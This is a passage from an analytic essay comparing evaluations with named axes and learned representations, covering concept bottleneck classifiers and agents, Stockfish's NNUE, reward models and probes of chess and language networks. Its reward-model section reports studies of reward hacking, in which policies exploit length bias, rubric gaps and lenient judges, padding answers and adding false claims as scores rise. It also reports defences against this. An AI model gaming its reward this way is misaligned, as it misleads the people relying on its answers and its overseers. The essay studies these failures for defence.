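| Trained predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 53.8% | about 11 |

The most accurate model was right about only 15.3% of the attributes it used. That is not much better than picking attributes at random, which would be right about 9% of the time, judging by two example birds in Panousis and Marcos that have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. CLIP's scores were poor to begin with. They ranked an image with an attribute above one without it only 56.5% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the trained predictor.

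Such a model can still recognise birds, perhaps because it computes its switches from a summary of the whole image and learns them from the species labels alone. The choice of which attributes to switch on can therefore carry information about the species, whatever those attributes are called. The unit labelled "red bill" may be on for a bird whose bill is black, while the head uses that unit as part of a code for the species.

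To score models on all these qualities together, Panousis and Marcos define Clarity as the harmonic mean of three fractions:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A)

S is the share of attributes left switched off, P is the share of switched-on attributes that are present, and A is the accuracy on species. A harmonic mean stays close to the lowest value it averages, so high accuracy can't make up for switching on the wrong attributes. The model in the first row of the table scores 0.33, and the model in the last row scores 0.72.

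Fifty people also judged, from the displayed concepts alone, whether a model had classified an image correctly. Their average trust in a model rose with its Clarity (a correlation of 0.97) and with the share of correct concepts (0.94). More accurate models did not earn more trust. With so few models in the comparison, the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 means little, and the share of correct concepts may explain most of the result.

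The study shows that accuracy alone understates how much named axes reduce performance. A designer who looked only at species would choose the first model in the table, but one who also needs correct attributes would choose the last and give up 5.7 points. On photographs of scenes, the corresponding models were 8.7 points apart.

These gaps don't strictly measure the performance lost by using named axes, because Panousis and Marcos did not include an unrestricted network. The models with better concepts also learned from attribute labels, so the models did not all have the same training data. Accuracy also doesn't always rise as concepts get worse. One existing method, adapted to the same attributes, identified 55.5% of the birds, and only 10.9% of its switched-on attributes were correct. Both figures are worse than those of any model in the table. Panousis and Marcos point out that the method's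 designers meant it for much larger vocabularies.

The results also show why encoder size has to be held fixed. Moving from the smaller image encoder to the larger one raised accuracy from 76.6% to 83.2% for the model in the first row, and from 69.6% to 77.5% for the model in the last row. Comparing the small version of the first model with the large version of the last would wrongly suggest that correct concepts improve accuracy slightly.

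Panousis and Marcos trace the problem to research that predates concept bottleneck models. Starting in 2009, researchers trained programs to recognise unfamiliar kinds of object from lists of attributes. As later methods focused on naming the object correctly, they often predicted its attributes less accurately. Some classifiers inferred an invisible trait from the background it usually appeared against.

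### What concepts cost an agent

An agent reaches new situations as it learns, so labels from early in training soon become inadequate. The straightforward solution is to label every state it encounters in training, which takes millions of labels.

*LICORICE* reduces the number of concept labels needed by alternating between learning concepts and training the policy. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps a random sample of the states it visits, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. Several concept predictors then label the sample, and the method requests true labels for the states on which they disagree most. It retrains the concept part of the network, freezes that part while training the policy, then repeats the cycle.

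| Task | States labelled by LICORICE | States labelled by the earlier method | LICORICE's reward, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 4 million | 100% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 300 | 4 million | 99% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% |

These savings are large, though someone would still have to supply about 35,000 values for Pong, which has seven concepts. In the experiments, the labels came from the games' code and memory rather than from people. With labels from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the agent reached 83% of the ceiling in the door task and 88% in the obstacle task, but stayed below 25% in the other three tasks. Newer models may label more accurately, but the pole and Pong tasks also require velocities, which a single frame doesn't show.

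The ceiling is the reward of an agent that receives the true concepts, so the table measures the reward lost by learning the concepts from images, not the reward lost by being restricted to them. This makes no difference for the pole and Pong, where the ceiling is also the highest score the game allows. In boxing, the ceiling was 86 out of a possible 100, so an unrestricted agent might have scored higher, and the experiment couldn't detect that.

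The lists also provide little evidence about whether a few hand-specified axes are enough, because coordinates, velocities and angles describe nearly everything that matters in these games. The designer of a household robot has no list that complete.

The Pong results followed the same pattern as the bird results. An agent whose labels all came from the first 5,000 states it met reached 98% of the ceiling, even though 54% of its concept readings were wrong. Many of the wrong readings may have been off by only a pixel or so, since each concept had at least 88 possible values and only an exact match counted as correct. Even so, the agent didn't need accurate concepts to score near the ceiling.

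A more basic problem with using this result to support named evaluations is that the evaluation that trains the agents in *LICORICE* is a learned representation. The policy chooses actions from concepts alone, which are named descriptions of the situation, but the critic, which estimates value during training, uses unnamed image features. The researchers warn that estimating value from concepts alone could be less accurate if the concepts miss something relevant.

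Delfosse and colleagues found that their agents, whose concepts describe the objects on the screen, were competitive with ordinary deep networks on several Atari games.

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained an ordinary agent to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, sorted its internal activity into 64 clusters, and then trained a new policy that received only the number of the current cluster. This policy won 99.1% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the unrestricted agent. The clusters mattered to the policy's play, since its win rate fell from 100% to about 52% when Pravetz replaced its moves in one cluster with random legal ones.

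The experiment tests a narrow channel rather than predefined axes, because nobody named these clusters before training. A choice among 64 clusters carries at most six bits (log₂ 64). The opponent was also too weak for the experiment to detect much loss in performance. Another agent in the study won 98% of its games even though its network put every position in the same cluster, so its policy couldn't respond to the board.

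The same method failed on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The ordinary agent earned 15.1 points per life, while the agent with clusters earned 0.3, the same as random play. According to Pravetz, the clusters grouped frames that looked alike but required opposite moves because the ball was travelling in different directions. The performance lost by using a channel can therefore range from almost none to nearly all, depending on the game.

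There is less evidence from larger systems. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* describes a layer of named concepts inside an agent's predictive model of its surroundings. On robot data, the layer had an average accuracy of 91.9% in recognising concepts such as whether an object was grasped. This shows that a robot can learn such concepts, but not how much they reduce its performance. For language models, *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) reports text classifiers that performed about as well as ordinary ones. To generate text, the paper's model needed a residual channel, so the concepts alone can't account for its fluency.

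### Stockfish before and after

Chess provides the clearest comparison, because one program, Stockfish, used a list of human concepts and then replaced it with a learned network. Stockfish has been among the strongest chess programs in the world for years. Like AlphaZero, it searches through possible continuations. It scores the position at the end of each one and uses these scores to compare the moves available now.

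For its first 12 years, Stockfish calculated that number from concepts that chess players would recognise, such as material, king safety and how freely the pieces can move. Experts wrote a formula for each term, and the program added them up. Suppose White is a pawn ahead, worth 1.0, has slightly more active pieces, worth 0.2, and has an exposed king, worth −0.8. The position then scores 0.4, and a player can see how each term contributed. The developers tuned the terms on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers that tests a proposed change by running thousands of games against the existing version.

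The replacement computes a score from basic facts about where the pieces stand. It is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", because a typical move changes only a few inputs and the program can reuse most of the previous calculation. Programmers first used the method for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network is small enough to run on an ordinary processor, though it roughly halves the number of positions Stockfish can examine per second.

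On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added the network to the program and published the results of two matches between the evaluations. In the first, of 60,000 games, the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, an advantage of 92.8 Elo points, plus or minus 2.1. The second match gave each player twice as much time and eight processor threads instead of one. Over 40,000 games, the network's advantage was 89.5 points, plus or minus 2.0.

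Elo is a scale for comparing players. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally strong players each score 50% on average. In the first match, the network scored 37,825 out of 60,000, or 63%, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. The formula converts this to a rating difference of about 93 points. The scale measures only relative strength, so a 93-point gap between two chess programs can't be compared with, say, a five-point gap in recognising birds.

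Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, used the network by default. It typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11, according to the release announcement. Other changes contributed to that result, so the August matches are better evidence about the evaluation.

Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation for almost three years, hoping that its code might suggest extra inputs for the network or improvements to the search. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, a copy of their note on the change, records that this "did not materialize", though they still considered the old evaluation "probably the best of its class". By then it made up about a quarter of the program's code, and Stockfish used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered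 Stockfish's playing strength by about two Elo points.

The developers' documentation dates the removal of the old evaluation to August 2023, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists a 13 July clean-up that followed the removal, so it must have happened by then. The first official release without the old evaluation was Stockfish 16.1, in 2024. That version added a second, smaller network to evaluate easily decided positions, which had been the last remaining use of the expert terms.

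### How far the chess result carries

According to the documentation, the final gap was about 250 Elo points, or an expected score of 81%. This figure exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of evaluation because the developers stopped improving the expert terms in 2020 but kept improving the networks, and they also adapted the search to the network. In the forum thread *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (2025), Jörg Oster doubted that those search changes would help the old evaluation at all. The original 93-point gap avoids both problems because both sides used the same program, whose search had until then been developed around the expert terms.

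In the August matches, both sides also had the same time and compute during play, and the network won despite examining fewer positions. However, the network had far more adjustable numbers than the expert formulas. This difference in size partly reflects a real disadvantage of named axes, because engineers can enlarge a network by changing a setting, but people have to come up with new ideas to extend a list of chess terms.

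The two evaluations had also learned from different data. The developers tuned the expert terms using game results. They trained the network on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth, so it learned to estimate what a search would find several moves ahead. The earliest scores presumably came from searches that used the expert terms. If so, the network initially learned from the evaluation it replaced, and its advantage came partly from learning the results of the search.

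A fairer test of the list would be to train a second network on the same searched scores, with only the values of the expert terms as input. If it played as well as NNUE, the list would be adequate and the problem would be adding the terms up. The developers' failed attempts to reuse the old code don't answer this, because the positions of the pieces already determine the value of every expert term. Giving the network those values as well could save it some calculation but would add no information. Learned evaluations can still contain human concepts, and researchers have found many of them inside AlphaZero.

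Whether the loss in strength was acceptable depends on what the program is for. In 2014, six years before it adopted the network, Stockfish beat Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, in a four-game match, even though he had help from an older chess program in two games and an extra pawn in the other two. A coach who wants to explain positions to students could reasonably have preferred the evaluation with readable terms, since it already played better than the coach or the students ever would. For a program competing with other programs, 93 points was far too much to give up.

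Chess also has an exact measure of success. The rules decide who has won, so the developers could play 100,000 games and count the results without understanding either evaluation. A robot that works among people has no such measure, because its designers may not have recorded the upset bystanders it drove past. A learned evaluation could then score well on everything they measured and still be worse than one with named axes. Some of the points that an agent appears to lose by using named axes might be ones the designers wouldn't want if they knew how they were earned. The same uncertainty affects reward models, whose scores stand in for human judgement.

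## Reward models with named attributes and reward models without them

Developers train language models on scores from reward models, so the choice between named and learned evaluations matters in practice. Training can amplify the effect of a fault in the score, because the language model changes its answers to score higher. Classifiers don't face this risk. A bird classifier with a short list of attributes makes mistakes on some birds, but the birds don't change in response.

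### Learning one score from comparisons

It is easier to collect people's choices between two answers than their ratings of many separate qualities. A standard reward model learns from such choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

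Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people made. The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and it predicts the same for scores of 102 and 101.

Suppose the people who supplied the comparisons often chose longer answers, and the reward model has learned to add half a point for every hundred words. Answer A deserves 2 points for helpfulness and has 100 words, so it scores 2.5. Answer B deserves 1 point but has 500 words, so it scores 3.5. The reward model predicts that people will prefer B 73% of the time. A language model trained on this score can gain two points by adding 400 words of padding.

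This is reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in a score and gets worse at what the score was meant to measure. If the score combined separate scores for helpfulness and length, a designer could see the half point and remove it.

### Attributes that people name

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from 13 attributes they chose, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and "too long". They had a language model rate each answer on each attribute from 1 to 10. They added the answer's length as another attribute, then fitted one weight per attribute so that the weighted sum predicted people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula.

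To test the model, they generated 16 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Claude 2, which was not used in the scoring, compared this answer with one picked at random. They also tested for reward hacking by choosing from more and more answers and checking whether the score from a separate "gold" reward model also rose. The correlations in the table measure how closely the two models' scores agreed.

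| Reward model | Win rate, assistant dialogues | Win rate, forum replies | Agreement with gold model, dialogues | Agreement with gold model, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 attributes, rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| 14 attributes, rated by Flan-T5 | 74.2% | 58.0% | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| One learned score, from Flan-T5 | 58.8% | 56.4% | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The last two rows are the fair comparison because they use the same underlying language model. The named attributes did better, especially at resisting exploitation. But on the dialogues, Flan-T5's rating for "helpfulness" alone achieved a win rate of 70.7%, so most of the gain came from asking a language model a direct question. The other attributes added 3.5 points, about the size of the standard error.

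The resistance to hacking may not come from the names either. The attribute model has only 14 fitted weights, which Go and colleagues suggest makes it less sensitive to noise in the data. They didn't test how well a single "helpfulness" rating resists hacking. Choosing among finished answers also puts much less optimization pressure on a score than training a policy on it.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Readability had a weight of +0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings but −0.120 with Flan-T5's, even though both sets of weights were fitted to the same human choices. Because the attributes overlap, the fit can assign weight to one or another, and a reader who saw only the second set might conclude that people dislike readable answers.

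ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, has 19 named attributes and lets their weights depend on the prompt. A small network reads the prompt and sets weights that add up to 1, so that safety can count for more in a question about weapons than in one about algebra. Wang and colleagues found that most of the attributes rose with an answer's length. To correct for this, they subtract a share of the verbosity rating from each one:

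r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity

They choose λᵢ so that the corrected attribute has no correlation with verbosity on a reference set of answers. Before the correction, the attribute labelled "helpfulness" partly measured length, which shows that a name doesn't guarantee what an attribute measures. The correction holds only for answers like those in the reference set, and a policy in training soon produces different ones.

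ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. The Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying network scored 83.6. ArmoRM had also learned from attribute ratings in eight datasets and comparisons in ten, so the difference can't be attributed to the named attributes alone. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy on ArmoRM's scores.

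Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticise ArmoRM for repeating some attributes, labelling attributes unevenly across datasets and never checking whether the model predicts them accurately. Their model is a concept bottleneck with ten attributes, whose weights, like ArmoRM's, depend on the prompt. GPT-4o supplied the labels by judging which of two answers was more honest, more coherent and so on.

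Because labels are expensive, the method selects those expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. The model learned the concepts faster than with randomly chosen labels, but its accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same. Laguna and colleagues present this as better interpretability with no loss of accuracy. It also shows that predicting the concepts more accurately didn't help the model predict preferences. Leakage is one possible reason, since the model learns concepts and preferences jointly. The experiments measure accuracy and don't test whether a policy could exploit the score.

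Named attributes may be useful even when the final score doesn't depend on them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a network that learns both an overall score and attribute ratings. Learning the ratings made the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar kinds of input, where existing defences struggled. Learning from comparisons also improved the attribute ratings, which are often poor because good data are scarce. The attribute ratings serve as extra training labels, much like the attributes that the ordinary bird network predicted as an additional task.

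### Rubrics

A fixed list of attributes has to suit every question. A rubric instead lists criteria for one prompt, and a language model acting as judge marks each criterion as met or not. If every weight is positive, the reward is

R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for saying when to call a doctor, 3 for recommending fluids and 2 for warning against aspirin. An answer that does the first two scores 0.8. An answer that does all three but recommends a dangerous dose of another drug scores 1, because no criterion covers doses.

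A policy can exploit this reward through the judge's mistakes or through gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked the judges' marks.

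At regular checkpoints, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to its judge. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

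Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. Most often, they accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a drug when the criterion asked for the drug and its dose. They also gave credit to answers that were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

The stronger judge did not solve the problem of gaps. On medical questions, when the three frontier models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a seven-point scale:

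| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those penalising errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The policy learned to satisfy more of the first kind of criteria and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

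The evidence that the rubrics' structure caused the decline is correlational, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The judges were language models, although they agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other. A 7-billion-parameter model may also lack the medical knowledge to add true claims when training rewards it for adding claims, so a larger model might lose less accuracy. Even so, the policy got worse as its score on the named criteria improved, and this is the most direct test of training a policy on such criteria.

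Researchers have proposed several defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the policy has no fixed set of criteria to exploit. To detect hacking, it checks whether the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores grows during training, since a constant gap could just mean that one judge is stricter. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues give a judge known biases so that they can identify when a policy starts to exploit each one.

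Dropping criteria at random can't add one that is missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that problem more directly by looking for defects in the rubric and repairing them before training.

### A narrow layer without names

A reward model can also have a bottleneck whose contents nobody specifies. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, present InfoRM, which compresses each answer into a small set of unnamed numbers S before scoring it. If X is the pair of answers and Y is the person's choice, training maximises

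I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

The first term rewards information that helps predict the choice. The second penalises everything else that S retains about the answers, and β sets how strict the penalty is. S should retain a detail such as length only as far as it helps predict what people choose.

The researchers trained policies on InfoRM and on a standard reward model, then had GPT-4 compare their answers. InfoRM's policies won far more often than they lost. A stronger baseline adds a common safeguard to the standard model, a penalty on the policy for moving too far from the probabilities it gave each word before training. Against that baseline, the results depended on the type of prompt:

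| Language model | Helpfulness prompts: InfoRM won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: InfoRM won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% |

InfoRM was clearly better on helpfulness but about equal on harmlessness, so a simple limit on the policy can sometimes help as much as a better score.

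The unnamed layer also helps to detect reward hacking. In the space of S, answers that GPT-4 flagged for signs of hacking, such as excessive caution, lay far from the original model's answers. Miao and colleagues adjust this distance for how much the original answers vary in each direction. They found the pattern with four language models and 15 datasets, but not in standard reward models. They can therefore raise an alarm when too many answers are outliers, or penalise the distance during training. With that penalty, Qwen2.5-7B won 33.9% of the harmlessness comparisons with the stronger baseline and lost 27.1%.

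Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use a different unnamed layer. Their model describes each answer by the amounts θₖ of many learned factors and gives each factor a general weight Φₖ. The score is

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

No amount or weight can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. If a factor makes predictions worse across the whole dataset, its weight can shrink until it has little effect.

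With 40,000 training comparisons and a small language model, accuracy rose from 68.8% for a standard Bradley–Terry model to 74.2% on data similar to the training set, and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. InfoRM scored 71.6% and 71.2% on the same two tests. The gain was much smaller for a strong reward model, from 93.1% to 93.6%. On a set of pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123, although nobody had specified length as a problem to correct.

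The evidence from trained policies is weaker than Duan and colleagues suggest. They report that training on their reward model raised one language model's average over eight benchmarks by 12.15 points and another's by 6.57. But the averages they print for the two starting models don't match the benchmark scores in the same table. Recalculated from those scores, the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points, and nearly all of the larger gain comes from two benchmarks, one on trivia and one on reading comprehension. Two human experts also compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of them and the starting model's in 31%. That comparison shows that training helped, but not that it helped more than training on a standard reward model would have.

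### Learning the dimensions first and naming them afterwards

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for dimensions in the preference comparisons themselves. For each of 550,000 pairs, they subtract a network's internal activity for the rejected answer from its activity for the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a separate scoring rule.

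Some of these rules seemed to specialise. One ranked 96.4% of humour comparisons correctly, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary reward model. However, chance probably inflates such figures, because they come from picking the best of 100 directions on the test examples, and some categories had fewer than 100 examples.

In a better test, Luo and colleagues used a few examples of a user's preferences to weight each direction. With 15 examples per category, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.3% for the ordinary model to 81.4%. Random directions weighted the same way reached 78.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from adapting to the examples, regardless of what the directions represented. With a larger underlying model, accuracy rose only from 87.1% to 88.5%. The researchers did not check what each direction measured.

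Sparse autoencoders provide more dimensions to name. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained one on the middle layer of a language model and made the reward a weighted sum of its features. In the largest version, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any answer. After training the reward model on preferences, they showed GPT-4o the passages that activated each feature and asked it to describe the feature.

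This model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test. A conventional model built by the developers of the same preference data scored 71.8. ArmoRM scored 66.5, but that comparison is less informative because ArmoRM had different training data. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the model's score to 68.4, so the learned features contributed to its performance. *SparseRM* (2025) uses a similar approach with a very small scoring layer and limited preference data.

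The names are less reliable than the scores. GPT-4o described one feature as relating to communication, privacy and ethical considerations. Passages that activate it include advice never to ask for sensitive information by email or text message, but also the closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A designer who raised this feature's weight to encourage ethical answers might get more polite endings instead.

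Zhang and colleagues also tested whether they could adjust the score by hand by multiplying the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. They could therefore control the reward model, but they didn't train a policy on the altered score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would become safer or find some other way to activate the feature.

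### Prevention or detection?

Named attributes and unnamed layers each reduced exploitation in some tests. Both limit what the score can depend on, and this limit may matter more than the names. Researchers could check by giving one reward model 14 named ratings and another 14 unnamed numbers, with the same data and underlying network, and then training policies on both. None of these studies makes that comparison.

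Named attributes have a clearer advantage in diagnosis. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 12,956 criteria by what they required and find that most of the weight was on criteria that rewarded adding content. They could also identify how the judges had gone wrong in 53,447 cases. InfoRM can flag an unusual answer, but someone has to read the answer to learn why it is unusual.

Detection can also work without an interpretable score. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the policy was to write certain answers when its instructions included the rubric and when they didn't. As training made the policy behave more as if it could see the rubric, the frontier models' scores rose too, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. When this measure stopped improving, it was nearly time to stop training, even though the weak judge's score was still rising.

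The named criteria also did not reveal the most serious fault, because the rubric largely left out false claims and padding. The researchers found these problems by asking judges about broad qualities such as correctness and conciseness. Those qualities have names too, so a longer or more general list of criteria might have caught the fault earlier. But the list would also have to cover the next fault, and training would keep pushing the policy towards whatever the list left out.

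### Who chooses the attributes and the weights

A list of attributes looks like a statement of human values, but people make fewer of the choices behind it than the names suggest.

| Reward model | Who or what chose the dimensions | What scores them | What sets the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | the researchers | a language model | human choices, one set for all prompts |
| ArmoRM | the makers of eight datasets | a layer trained on ratings | a network, for each prompt |
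| Laguna and colleagues | the researchers | a network trained on GPT-4o's labels | a network, for each prompt |
| Rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues | an automated system, from reference answers | a language model | the rubric |
| Zhang and colleagues | training, with names from GPT-4o | the sparse autoencoder | preference data |

In ArmoRM, a person can see how much weight honesty received in a particular conversation, but a network with no named parts sets that weight. The evaluation therefore still depends on a learned representation when values conflict. A rubric lists its weights, so a doctor can object that a warning about aspirin deserves more than 2 points.

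Having experts write the list doesn't remove the bias towards adding content. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 76.1% of the rubric weight rewards the presence of something. The physicians may have been right about every item, because a rubric can work well for grading answers that weren't written to satisfy it but poorly as a training target.

The method of Luo and colleagues lets users set the weights themselves by choosing between a few pairs of answers, without naming any quality. They found that the weight for storytelling tended to be low when the weight for scientific rigour was high, so one fixed compromise would serve some users badly. But a user who chooses this way can't see what else she has asked for, and the researchers warn that an unexamined direction could capture a harmful preference.

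## Human-meaningful axes found inside learned representations

Premise 6 is that reading human-meaningful axes from a learned representation after training would work less well than building them in. Koh and colleagues' experiments supported this premise because probes recovered bird and x-ray concepts from ordinary networks less accurately than bottleneck models predicted them. Researchers have since found human concepts in much larger networks not designed to contain them, and have sometimes changed a network's behaviour through those concepts.

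### Probes and steering

Let z be the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for some input. The usual probe is a weighted sum of them:

ĉ = w · z + b

Researchers choose w and b so that ĉ matches human labels for a concept on one set of examples, then test the probe on another set. Suppose the robot that must stop for danger or an upset bystander has an ordinary network with no named axes. Its designers can record the network's activity in a few thousand situations, label the dangerous ones and fit a danger probe. If they realize a year later that the robot should also stop for upset bystanders, they can fit a second probe without retraining the network.

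An accurate probe shows that a layer holds the information in an accessible form, but the network may never use it. The robot's camera records the floor's colour, and a probe might read it perfectly even though the robot behaves the same on every floor. A probe can also learn something that merely accompanies the concept. If a red lamp flashed during every danger the designers recorded, their danger probe may detect only the lamp.

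Steering tests whether the network uses a direction. Researchers take a direction v and add some multiple of it to the activity while the network runs:

z ← z + αv

If adding the danger direction makes the robot stop in an empty room, later layers respond to that direction. A large strength α can push the activity far outside anything that occurred in training, and the robot's behaviour is then weak evidence of how it normally works.

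### Human concepts in chess networks

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it couldn't have copied human concepts from them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its network for the terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation, which still used expert formulas. They added 116 other concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and a training penalty made each probe rely on only a small fraction of them. This kept the probes simple, so that they would detect concepts the network had already computed rather than compute those concepts themselves.

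A probe of the middle of the trained network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Many concepts were easier to read from inside the network than from the raw board. The network can put information already on the board into a form that a weighted sum can use.

In 12 of the probe's worst errors, it rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before scoring the position, so its formula doesn't have to account for them. AlphaZero's network does have to account for them, because its search may stop halfway through an exchange. A network can therefore learn a concept that is close to a human one but differs where the network's task requires it. The probes could barely detect other concepts, many of them about pawns, anywhere in the network, although this may be partly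 due to the restriction on the probes.

Linear probes could read some concepts only in certain layers. Their accuracy for threats and material balance peaked in early layers and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use this information and discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in a grandmaster-level chess model built as a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their probes for six concepts, including control of the centre, were 70–85% accurate in layers 2 to 5 but only 50–65% by layer 15. Accuracy also fell by 10–20% on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces, making memorised openings useless.

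Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. The decline across layers doesn't establish this, because the last layers have to turn the network's computation into a move and may no longer represent a concept that earlier layers have already used. The Chess960 test was also small, with 240 positions for six concepts. Still, anyone who wants to interpret a trained network has to search for the right layer, since the usual practice of looking at the last one could miss much of what earlier layers represent.

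Neither study shows that the networks use the concepts. McGrath and colleagues explain why this is hard to test in chess. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shielding the king. Moving it to safety would put the king in check, so an experimenter can't change one concept without changing another. Altering the network's activity directly avoids this problem but may produce a state that corresponds to no real position.

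"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" found that human concepts could partly predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. Material was the main predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important much later. This is a correlation, but it concerns how the network evaluates a position rather than how it represents the board.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

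The most detailed steering experiments on evaluative concepts come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started from 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "proud". For each word, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in all. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through events and behaviour.

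They then recorded the model's activity as it processed each story, about two-thirds of the way through its layers. For each emotion e they calculated

v_e = average activity in stories about e − average over all the emotions

They also removed the main directions along which activity varied in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion. This produced one vector per word.

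The vectors responded to situations as well as to wording. In one test, a cheerful user said that Tylenol had taken all the pain away and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the user sounded just as happy.

The first principal component of the vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounted for 26% of the variation. The second accounted for 15% and roughly matched arousal. For the 45 words that also appear in an older study of human ratings, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. The remaining 59% of the variation lies outside these two axes, so they leave out much of what distinguishes the vectors.

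### From emotion vectors to behaviour

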